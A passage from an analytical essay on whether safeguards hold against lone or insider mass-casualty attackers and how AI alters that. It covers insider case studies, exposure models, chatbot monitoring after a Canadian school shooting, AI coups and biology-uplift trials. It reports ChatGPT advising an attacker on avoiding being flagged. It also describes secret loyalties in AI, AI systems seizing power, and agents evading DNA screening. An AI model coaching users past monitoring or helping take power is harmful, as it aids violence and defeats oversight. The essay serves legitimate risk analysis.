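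The changes came from an account with permission to alter the project's code. Freund thought the account's owner was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in, and considered the break-in less likely. Ivan Delalande (2024) quoted this judgement in a reply on the same mailing list and urged closer scrutiny of recent changes to Linux itself that involved the same person. Nobody has publicly established who controlled the account, so this attacker may have been a team.

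### The cases side by side

| Case | Main safeguards | Why they failed | Who noticed | What limited the harm | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | Vetting and laboratory security | Rules went unenforced and vetters missed warnings | A doctor in Florida | Antibiotics, a disease that rarely spreads between people, perhaps the sender's aims | 5 |
| Breivik | Street closure, police response | Officials left the closure unfinished and a tip unread | A member of the public | His weapons, and eventually the police | 77 |
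| Germanwings 9525 | Locked cockpit door, medical checks | The door faced outwards and doctors did not tell the airline | A doctor, who did not alert the employer | The number of people on board | 150 |
| Khan | Export controls, state oversight | Pakistan exempted a trusted man from oversight | Foreign agents, then a customer | Libya's decision to disarm | None directly |
| XZ Utils | Public review of code | A trusted account made the changes | An engineer investigating slow logins | Early discovery and slow adoption of new versions | None |

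### Starting past the outer safeguards

Breivik was the only clear outsider. The others already had access that an outside attacker would have had to gain. A co-pilot does not need to hijack an aircraft, and the owner of a trusted account does not need to break into a software project. If the Department of Justice was right, Ivins had a dangerous strain of anthrax, equipment and experience, whereas Aum probably never obtained a dangerous strain.

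Insider access makes a multi-step attack more likely to succeed. If an attack has six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, an insider whose job already gets them past three will succeed 12.5% of the time, eight times as often as an equally skilled outsider who must pass all six. The assumption that safeguards fail independently is also less accurate for insiders, because a single decision to trust someone can give them access to the locked room, the equipment and the records.

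Organisations find insiders hard to guard against, partly because they have to trust their employees to function. Bunn and Sagan, in *Insider Threats*, attribute part of the problem to cognitive and organisational biases that lead institutions to play down the danger from their own staff. Vetting people only when they are hired also misses whatever happens to them afterwards. Fort Detrick's workers did not have to be re-vetted periodically until 2009, and the Army withdrew Ivins's access to the strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house, according to a later CBS News report.

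### Safeguards built against a different attacker

Designers of safeguards usually have a particular attacker in mind. The cockpit door is the clearest example, since it was designed to stop a group of hijackers but let a lone co-pilot lock out his captain. Export controls are designed for governments that want to stop their citizens from selling nuclear technology, but in Pakistan the seller was the man in charge of much of that technology.

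Some safeguards can hinder lone attackers as well as groups. The street closure planned in Oslo would have obstructed one bomber as well as ten, but it failed because nobody finished it. Better laboratory security would have hindered a thief with or without accomplices. Lone attackers most reliably avoid the safeguards that depend on contact between plotters, such as informers, intercepted messages and recruits who lose their nerve.

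### Warnings that nobody combined

Someone had a relevant warning before most of these attacks, or early enough to reduce their toll. The obstacle differed each time. Lubitz's doctors had no clear rule for sharing what they knew, the investigators vetting Ivins had a psychiatrist's name but didn't contact her, and the Norwegian police left a note of the attacker's number plate on a desk. Sharing more information would have helped with Lubitz, but the Norwegian police needed to act faster on what they already had.

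Acting on every warning would harm many innocent people. Suppose that one of 10,000 employees is dangerous, and that a screening method catches 90% of dangerous people but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 100 harmless employees and probably the dangerous one. If the employer dismissed everyone flagged, about 99% of them would be harmless. Innocent people also came under suspicion in the anthrax investigation. The FBI conducted preliminary investigations of 1,040 people, and Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick researcher, became widely known as a person of interest in 2002 before genetic evidence excluded him.

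Mandatory reporting can also drive people away from help. A pilot who expects to lose his licence for admitting to depression has a reason to hide it, as Lubitz did. The French investigators therefore wanted both clearer rules for doctors and support for pilots who feared for their careers. Together, these measures might get more warnings to someone who can act, though neither would make warnings reliable.

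### How lucky the discoveries were

Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was curious about a delay that others might have ignored. The discovery was lucky, but less so than it seems if many people were in a position to make it. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.5% chance of noticing something odd and pursuing it, there was about a 99% chance that at least one of them would. A society with many observant engineers and doctors gets this protection without planning it.

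Assuming independence overstates the chance of detection here, because a better-made backdoor might have caused no delay, and all 1,000 people would then have missed it for the same reason (a common-cause failure). Chance detection also takes time. Freund needed weeks and American doctors needed 16 days, which was soon enough to limit the damage from XZ and the anthrax letters, but the passengers on flight 9525 had only minutes.

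### Cases chosen by their outcome

Defenders of the claim can reply, with good reason, that these five cases are well known because safeguards failed in them, so they cannot show how often safeguards fail. To learn that, researchers would also have to count the insiders who considered an attack and gave up, those whom a colleague or a check stopped, and the far larger number who never thought of it.

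The evidence about that larger number favours the defenders. According to ProPublica, the FBI ruled out as many as 419 people who could have had access to Ivins's flask or to spores from it. On the official account, hundreds of people worked within reach of a dangerous strain under very poor security, and one misused it. Airline pilots make millions of flights a year behind locked doors, and almost none has tried to crash the plane, as Lubitz did. Much of this safety exists because few people want to commit mass murder, and that part would remain even if the safeguards failed.

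Defenders can also point out that none of the five cases directly killed 1,000 people, and two killed nobody. Institutions also learned from their failures. The Army laboratory adopted a comprehensive security programme in 2003 with closer tracking of germs, and staff with access to its most secure rooms now undergo regular medical and behavioural screening. This supports the conditional form of the claim, although the improvements came after the attack and mainly protect against it happening again.

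Because these cases were selected for their success, they cannot be used to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they are more useful for judging the risk over a decade. Breivik and Lubitz each killed more than 50 people, less than four years apart, and both attacks count towards that risk however many other pilots never harm anyone. At the lowest threshold, therefore, mass killing by one person is rare but cannot be called improbable over a decade. This is not an estimate for AI misuse, since neither man used AI.

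The risk over a decade also depends on how many people have access. If each of 420 people had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of attempting and completing an attack, the chance of at least one attack in a decade would be about 4%. With 10,000 such people, it would be about 63%. These figures are invented to illustrate how an insider threat can be negligible for any one employer but serious for a whole country.

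### Why the tolls stayed below 1,000

Critics also reply to the defenders' point about death tolls that, in several cases, the means available to the attacker limited the number of deaths. Breivik had a bomb and guns. Lubitz had one airliner with 150 people in it, and no guard or inspector intervened to reduce the toll. If a lone attacker had access to something that could spread or multiply, the same failures of vetting and communication could have had much worse results.

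The critics' argument is strongest for Germanwings and weaker for the other cases. Antibiotics limited the harm from the anthrax letters, early discovery limited the harm from the XZ backdoor, and a faster police response would have saved lives on Utøya. Checks also affect what an attacker can obtain, since governments restrict who can handle dangerous germs.

How much AI could add to the threat depends on what stopped the other people at Fort Detrick from carrying out the attack. The Department of Justice ruled them out as suspects partly because they lacked the ability or the opportunity to prepare the material. If it was right about their ability, a lack of skill kept most people with access from being dangerous, and an AI system that supplied the skill could increase the threat even if physical security held. The National Research Council, however, found no scientific basis for estimating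 how much skill the attack had required. If it required little, many of those people could already have carried it out, and their lack of intent protected the public.

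## Checks that depend on other people

The fourth premise is that plots need other people, who talk or refuse to help. Anyone who recruits accomplices has to tell them at least part of the plan, and each of them may then inform the police, make a careless mistake or back out. Even someone who refuses to join knows that a plot exists. Breivik and Lubitz avoided these risks by acting alone. AI could let more people do the same if it can do work that once required an accomplice. But a plotter who uses a chatbot also risks exposure, because the company that runs it can read the conversation.

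### How the risk of exposure grows

Suppose that each member of a plot has a 5% chance per year of exposing it, by betrayal or by mistake, and that the members' chances are independent. The chance that a plot of *m* people comes to light within *t* years is then

1 − 0.95^(*m* × *t*).

A plot of 20 people has a 64% chance of exposure within a year, and a person acting alone has a 5% chance.

| People in the plot | Three months | One year | Five years |
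|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 6% | 23% | 72% |
| 20 | 23% | 64% | 99% |

The calculated risk of detection depends only on the number of people multiplied by the time they need, so 20 people who finish in three months run the same risk as five who take a year. AI could therefore make a plot harder to detect either by replacing people or by speeding up their work.

The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Exposing a plot also does not guarantee that anyone stops it, as the police's slow response to warnings about Aum Shinrikyo showed.

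Members of the same group are unlikely to be independent either, because a shared faith or family ties can keep all of them quiet. Suppose half of all 20-person groups are close-knit, and each member has a 0.5% chance of exposing the group within a year. The other half are loose, and each member has a 9.5% chance. The average is still 5%, but the share of groups exposed within a year falls from 64% to 48%. Of the groups that remain secret, 87% are close-knit. The need for accomplices therefore works well as a safeguard against most groups, but not against the few that are best at keeping secrets.

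### What lone attackers tell others

People who act alone still tend to tell others about their views or plans. Researchers call this leakage, and it gives friends, relatives and the police a chance to intervene. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79% of cases other people knew about the person's commitment to an extremist ideology, in 64% friends or relatives knew that the person intended to engage in terrorism, and in 58% someone knew something specific about the preparations. Chatham House, a London research institute, also notes that investigators usually find contacts or leakage that cast doubt on how isolated a lone attacker was.

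A later study, *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2024), recorded what happened after such disclosures. The percentages imply a sample of 74 people, all of whom had disclosed something at least once.

| What followed the disclosure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody took further action | 38% |
| Someone reported it, and the police arrested the person in time | 18% |
| Someone gave the person help | 9.5% |
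| The police knew but took no further action | 9.5% |
| The police caught the person after the attack | 7% |
| Nobody saw the disclosure | 6% |
| The warning came too late | 5% |
| The police knew but did not prevent the attack | 4% |
| The police ran a sting operation | 3% |

Timely arrests and sting operations together account for only about 20% of the cases. If the two samples are comparable, disclosure led the police to stop about one lone attacker in eight (0.64 × 0.20), which is much less reassuring than the finding that most of them tell someone.

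The true figure could be higher, because studies of terrorists leave out people whose friends talked them out of an attack. The 64% may exaggerate how useful the warnings were, since a remark that sounded like a bad joke at the time can look like a clear statement of intent after an attack. Many people also say alarming things and never hurt anyone, and neither study was designed to count them.

In Gill's sample, 69% of the attackers made disclosures in person, and 18% did so on social media. Friends heard these disclosures more often than family did. Friends and family know the speaker well enough to judge whether he is serious, but loyalty or disbelief may keep them from calling the police.

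### Refusal and obedience

Someone inside an institution can also protect society by declining to follow a procedure or an order. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on September 26, 1983. The centre's satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently set off the warnings.

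Petrov may well have prevented a nuclear war, but he did not control any missiles, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate. He also had to judge whether the warning was true, which is different from refusing to take part in something he knew to be a crime. And the case shows only what one officer did, although the system's safety depended on what any officer on that shift would have done.

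State mass killings are evidence that subordinates often obey. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted at once. The battalion shot around 1,500 people that day. Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads found a way out of shooting, and the battalion had more than enough other men to continue the killing.

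One person's refusal may also make others more likely to refuse. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 reached it. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a massacre, but the result suggests that whether someone refuses or obeys depends partly on what others do.

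People's refusal to take part should protect society better against small groups than against governments. A government can give orders to employees who are used to obeying, while a small group planning an attack has to persuade each recruit to join. This protection should come mostly at the recruitment stage, because those who join have already shown that they are willing, and cults can demand obedience much as an army does.

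### AI in place of accomplices

This protection weakens if AI can do the work of people who might have refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on other people today, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would not need their consent.

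"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which advanced AI would make coups easier. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others believe to be neutral. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI powerful enough to help them take over. The paper is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. According to the paper, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to stage such a coup.

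One objection is that a plotter who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI instead. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at LessWrong, an online forum, argued that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own goals to take power, since the plotter could not easily use humans to control them at the same time. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it should not reassure the public much, because a coup that ends with AI systems in power is still a catastrophe.

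AI systems may also refuse, since companies train them to turn down requests to help with violence. Copies of one model will probably all respond to an illegal order in nearly the same way, whereas soldiers may differ. Good training could therefore make refusal more dependable than it is in any army, but a flaw in the training, or a leader able to change it, could remove all the refusals at once. A coup would also still need soldiers until robots could replace them, because AI that writes plans and software cannot occupy a building.

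The argument applies only partly to small plots. A head of state can control how an AI workforce behaves, and a frontier AI company can keep its best model to itself. A small group can do neither, and usually rents the same model as everyone else, with the same refusals. AI also cannot carry equipment or deliver a weapon for the group.

On the other hand, a small group planning an attack needs far less from AI than a coup leader does. It needs cooperation only until the attack, because it does not have to govern afterwards. AI would have to replace only a few people with useful skills, such as a programmer, a translator or someone with scientific training, rather than an army. If AI reduced a plot from five people to one, the yearly chance of exposure in the example would fall from 23% to 5%, and the remaining person would not have to approach anyone who might refuse. AI well short of surpassing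 the best human experts could have this effect if it were good enough to replace the particular accomplice a plotter would have needed.

### A company that can see the conversation

An attacker who uses a commercial chatbot reveals his interests to a company that may report him. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained employees then read them in context. The company bans users who break its rules and investigates a small number of cases in more depth. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, it notifies the police.

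Chatbots have already featured in several attacks. On January 1, 2025, a US soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people and killing himself. A week later, the police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had provided information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. In that response, OpenAI did not say whether anyone at the company had noticed the conversations before the attack.

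On May 17, 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and dying in the explosion. According to US prosecutors, he had sought information about explosives from an AI chat program. The court papers did not name the program, so it is impossible to judge what its maker knew. Prosecutors also charged a second man with supplying materials to the bomber, but he died in custody before trial. If the charge was correct, the bomber still needed an accomplice despite using the chatbot.

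Much more is known about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school, five of them children, and then died by suicide. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated system had detected the attacker's account and that employees had reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting.

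The attacker kept using ChatGPT after the ban. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered a second account after the attacker's name became public, although the company has a system for finding banned users who return. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had discussed the effects of a weapon in a classroom with the attacker and had given advice on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article.

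A report to the police might not have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and the attack came almost eight months after the ban. But that gap also shows a weakness in requiring a threat to be imminent before the company reports it, because an attack eight months away does not meet that test. A plot to make a weapon capable of killing thousands could take years. If the company waits until such an attack is close, it gives up the early warning it could have provided from seeing the conversation.

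None of the three attacks reached the lowest threshold, 50 deaths, and most of the others on record probably didn't either. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's account of a British public inquiry, describes a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers used AI, involving 11 models and more than 70 deaths. The average is roughly two deaths per case, and the list does not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

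### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI changed its policy faster than Canada changed its law. O'Leary wrote in her February 26 letter that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so it could refer a user to police even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the criteria had changed.

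OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown of the figure, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 200 is many or few, or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

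For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they become aware of, and software can recognise known images automatically. Intent to commit violence is much harder to recognise, and the duty to report it is much less clear. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, law professor Bryan Choi explains that a chatbot does not have the "special relationship" with a user that a therapist has with a patient, so it is difficult to hold its maker liable for failing to warn the police.

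The courts may still clarify this. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), and survivors and witnesses have filed their own suits. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting.

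Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, on June 10, 2026. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans, according to *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. This duty does not include telling the police, but a new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should contact law enforcement, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*. A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on the bill on November 19, 2026, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

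### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and many would object to a company reading their conversations and passing some to the police. The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues in the TechCentral.ie article that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Others quoted there warn that monitoring software could disproportionately flag members of minorities, and that people may stop using chatbots for mental-health support if they fear being reported.

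Errors are also unavoidable. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the same article that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist plotting a murder or a scientist studying dangerous pathogens from someone planning a real crime. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalls in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that automatic reporting of child abuse images also caught parents who had photographed their children in the bath.

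As with screening employees, even a very accurate system could flag mostly harmless people. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning serious violence. If the company reported 90% of those 500 and only one in 100,000 of the others, the police would receive 450 useful reports and about 5,000 mistaken ones. The police would send armed officers to the homes of some of the people wrongly reported.

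Defenders of reporting can answer that human review and a high threshold reduce these mistakes, and that the police can make discreet enquiries before doing anything drastic. But a higher threshold also misses more attackers, as it did at Tumbler Ridge. The privacy objection is therefore a good reason to set clear rules, have outside oversight, and tell users when the company may share their conversations. It is a weaker reason never to report someone the company's own employees consider dangerous.

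### Models without an observer

Bill C-34 would probably not cover a model that runs on a person's own computer, where no company can see the conversation. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, another law firm's analysis, quotes a definition that covers only systems that communicate over the internet and are publicly accessible through a website or application.

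In the exposure calculation, if AI let one person do the work of 20, the yearly chance of exposure would fall from 64% to 5% without an observer. If a company had a 10% chance per year of noticing the person and alerting the police, the chance of exposure would be 14.5%, about the same as for a plot of three people. To bring it back to 64%, the company would need about a 62% chance per year of doing so.

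These figures exaggerate the loss for most plots, which never had 20 members. A company could also do better than 10% against someone who asks openly about mass murder for months. But reporting gives careful attackers a reason to switch to a model that no one monitors, even a less capable one. How many switch will depend partly on how far such models lag behind commercial ones.

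## What AI changes in skill and materials

An attacker who recruits nobody and uses an AI model that no company monitors still has to make a weapon that works. The fifth premise is that AI helps with few of the six steps of an attack and leaves the rest as hard as before. Researchers have tested this mainly in biology, where information may matter most, and mainly for the first step, which is skill.

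### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift depends on what a person could do without AI, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds nothing for someone who owns the textbook. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay on AI as a normal technology, developed a test based on this idea with Rishi Bommasani and other colleagues in a 2024 paper on openly released models. An analyst has to describe the threat, establish the risk and defences that existed without the models, and then show how much risk the models add, known as the marginal risk. Kapoor and his colleagues concluded that the research available at the time was not good enough to measure marginal risk.

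A large relative uplift can be small in absolute terms. Suppose one novice in 1,000 can complete a task with the internet alone and three in 1,000 can with AI, a threefold uplift. Among a million novices, 2,000 more could complete the task, but among 300 who want to commit mass murder, the expected increase is less than one person.

The choice of baseline matters too. A developer who compares each new model with the models already on sale might find ten times in a row that the new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10%, and call each increase negligible. Together, the ten increases would multiply that chance by 2.6.

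Researchers can rarely test how much AI helps people make real weapons. Such tests could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so researchers often use harmless tasks that need similar skills. They then have to judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

### Skill at a computer

Early studies found little uplift from AI, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a slight, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI. Both studies used models that are now far out of date.

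More recent results for work at a computer are much stronger. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The best model scored 43.8% on it, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions in early 2025.

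A model that beats experts on a test may still be wrong more than half the time, and a novice may not notice. Chan and colleagues therefore think people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. If so, studies of novices could miss the people whom AI is most likely to make dangerous.

### A trial with 153 novices

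Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps with the practical work. Earlier laboratory studies involved ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no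 instructions for the experiments. They had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

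*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the predictions 77 forecasters made before the results came out. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
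| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |

The AI group did no better, but nine successes in total are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. A trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

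Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring liquids and analysing genetic material. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%.

Small gains can compound over several steps, but the 1.4-fold gain can't simply be multiplied across them. The same statistical model estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for the whole core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas three independent 1.4-fold gains would nearly triple the chance of completing it.

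AI helped more clearly with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of participants grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. With more than eight weeks, some of these people might have finished the whole sequence.

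The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. People who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos may convey tacit knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like, better than written advice does.

Defenders of the claim can reasonably cite this trial, since it is the best direct evidence that AI models with excellent test scores did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. But the results from its internet-only group are less reassuring. More than half learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher, and five completed the entire core sequence. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a weaker barrier than the history of secret weapons programmes suggests, at least for people who have a good laboratory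 and no need for secrecy.

The trial is weak evidence about a complete attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. It also cannot show what 2026 models can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer errors in the work where their participants struggled. No trial of comparable size appears to have tested 2026 models. The forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, but forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves on tests.

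A member of the trial team wants such trials every six months and argues in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that the main obstacle is finding skilled staff, not money. The article also notes that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### What AI developers report

AI companies have tested newer models, though mostly through written tests. Anthropic's system card of June 2026, a technical report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, distinguishes help with known weapons from help with novel ones. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards, and only vetted users can access the biological capabilities of Mythos 5.

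A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, though it says this is hard to state with full confidence. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Specialists found Mythos 5 good at planning and at combining knowledge from different fields, but they also found arithmetic mistakes, overoptimistic plans and invented quantities that the model presented as confidently as real ones. Its instructions for larger-scale chemical production still required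 trained chemists.

The evidence that came closest to the CB-2 threshold was an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, planned a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams without specialist knowledge of plant disease outperformed all three teams that had it. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The exercise involved only six teams, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Every team had AI, so the exercise can't show how well the non-specialists would have done without it.

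Anthropic reached the same two judgements in later system cards, for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent and rated it "High" for biological and chemical capability. It called the rating a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The ratings show only that neither company could rule out the danger, not that a novice could make a weapon.

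Outsiders have checked only some of this. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's own biological tests, and outside experts graded several exercises. But Anthropic arranged this work and published only a summary. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how transparent and verifiable the documentation was but did not test the models. Anthropic does not appear to have published an outside biological assessment of Mythos 5.1.

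Companies might play down a danger that would delay a release, or exaggerate it because a dangerous model sounds powerful. Without more outside testing, readers have to take the CB-1 and CB-2 judgements largely on trust. These judgements are still useful evidence, because the 2025 trial could not cover these models or people with this much expertise.

### Materials and the screening of DNA orders

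AI can help an attacker plan a purchase, and Anthropic's testers rated Mythos 5 highly on this. But a supplier still has to sell the material. For many biological weapons, an important supplier is a company that makes DNA to order. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. The company can check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it.

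American companies have screened orders for synthetic DNA mostly voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement attached to federal research funding. Under the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that met the framework's conditions. The rule put pressure on suppliers through these customers but didn't cover buyers without federal funding.

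An executive order of May 5, 2025 then required agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. A Congressional Research Service report found that they had still not done so, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. ASPR was still promising a new framework on its page in September 2026.

A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In a June letter covered in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The British government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech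 Act.

Voluntary screening has performed poorly in at least one test. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, in an FBI-approved test, 36 of 38 suppliers had filled orders designed to raise alarms. They ran the test before the American framework took effect, so it provides little evidence about how well compulsory screening would work.

AI may make it harder to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Many screening systems compare orders with known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that these systems may miss AI-designed sequences that do the same thing but look different. They also describe a benchmark in which every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading screening. The benchmark was run on computers, and a supplier that also checks its customers has another chance to stop an order that passes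 sequence screening.

DNA screening does not stop insiders who already have a dangerous organism. It also does not cover chemical or nuclear materials, which depend on separate controls. Anthropic's chemical specialists found that some attack plans made with Mythos 5 relied on unregulated goods, although the plans were not tested.

### Testing, delivery and staying undetected

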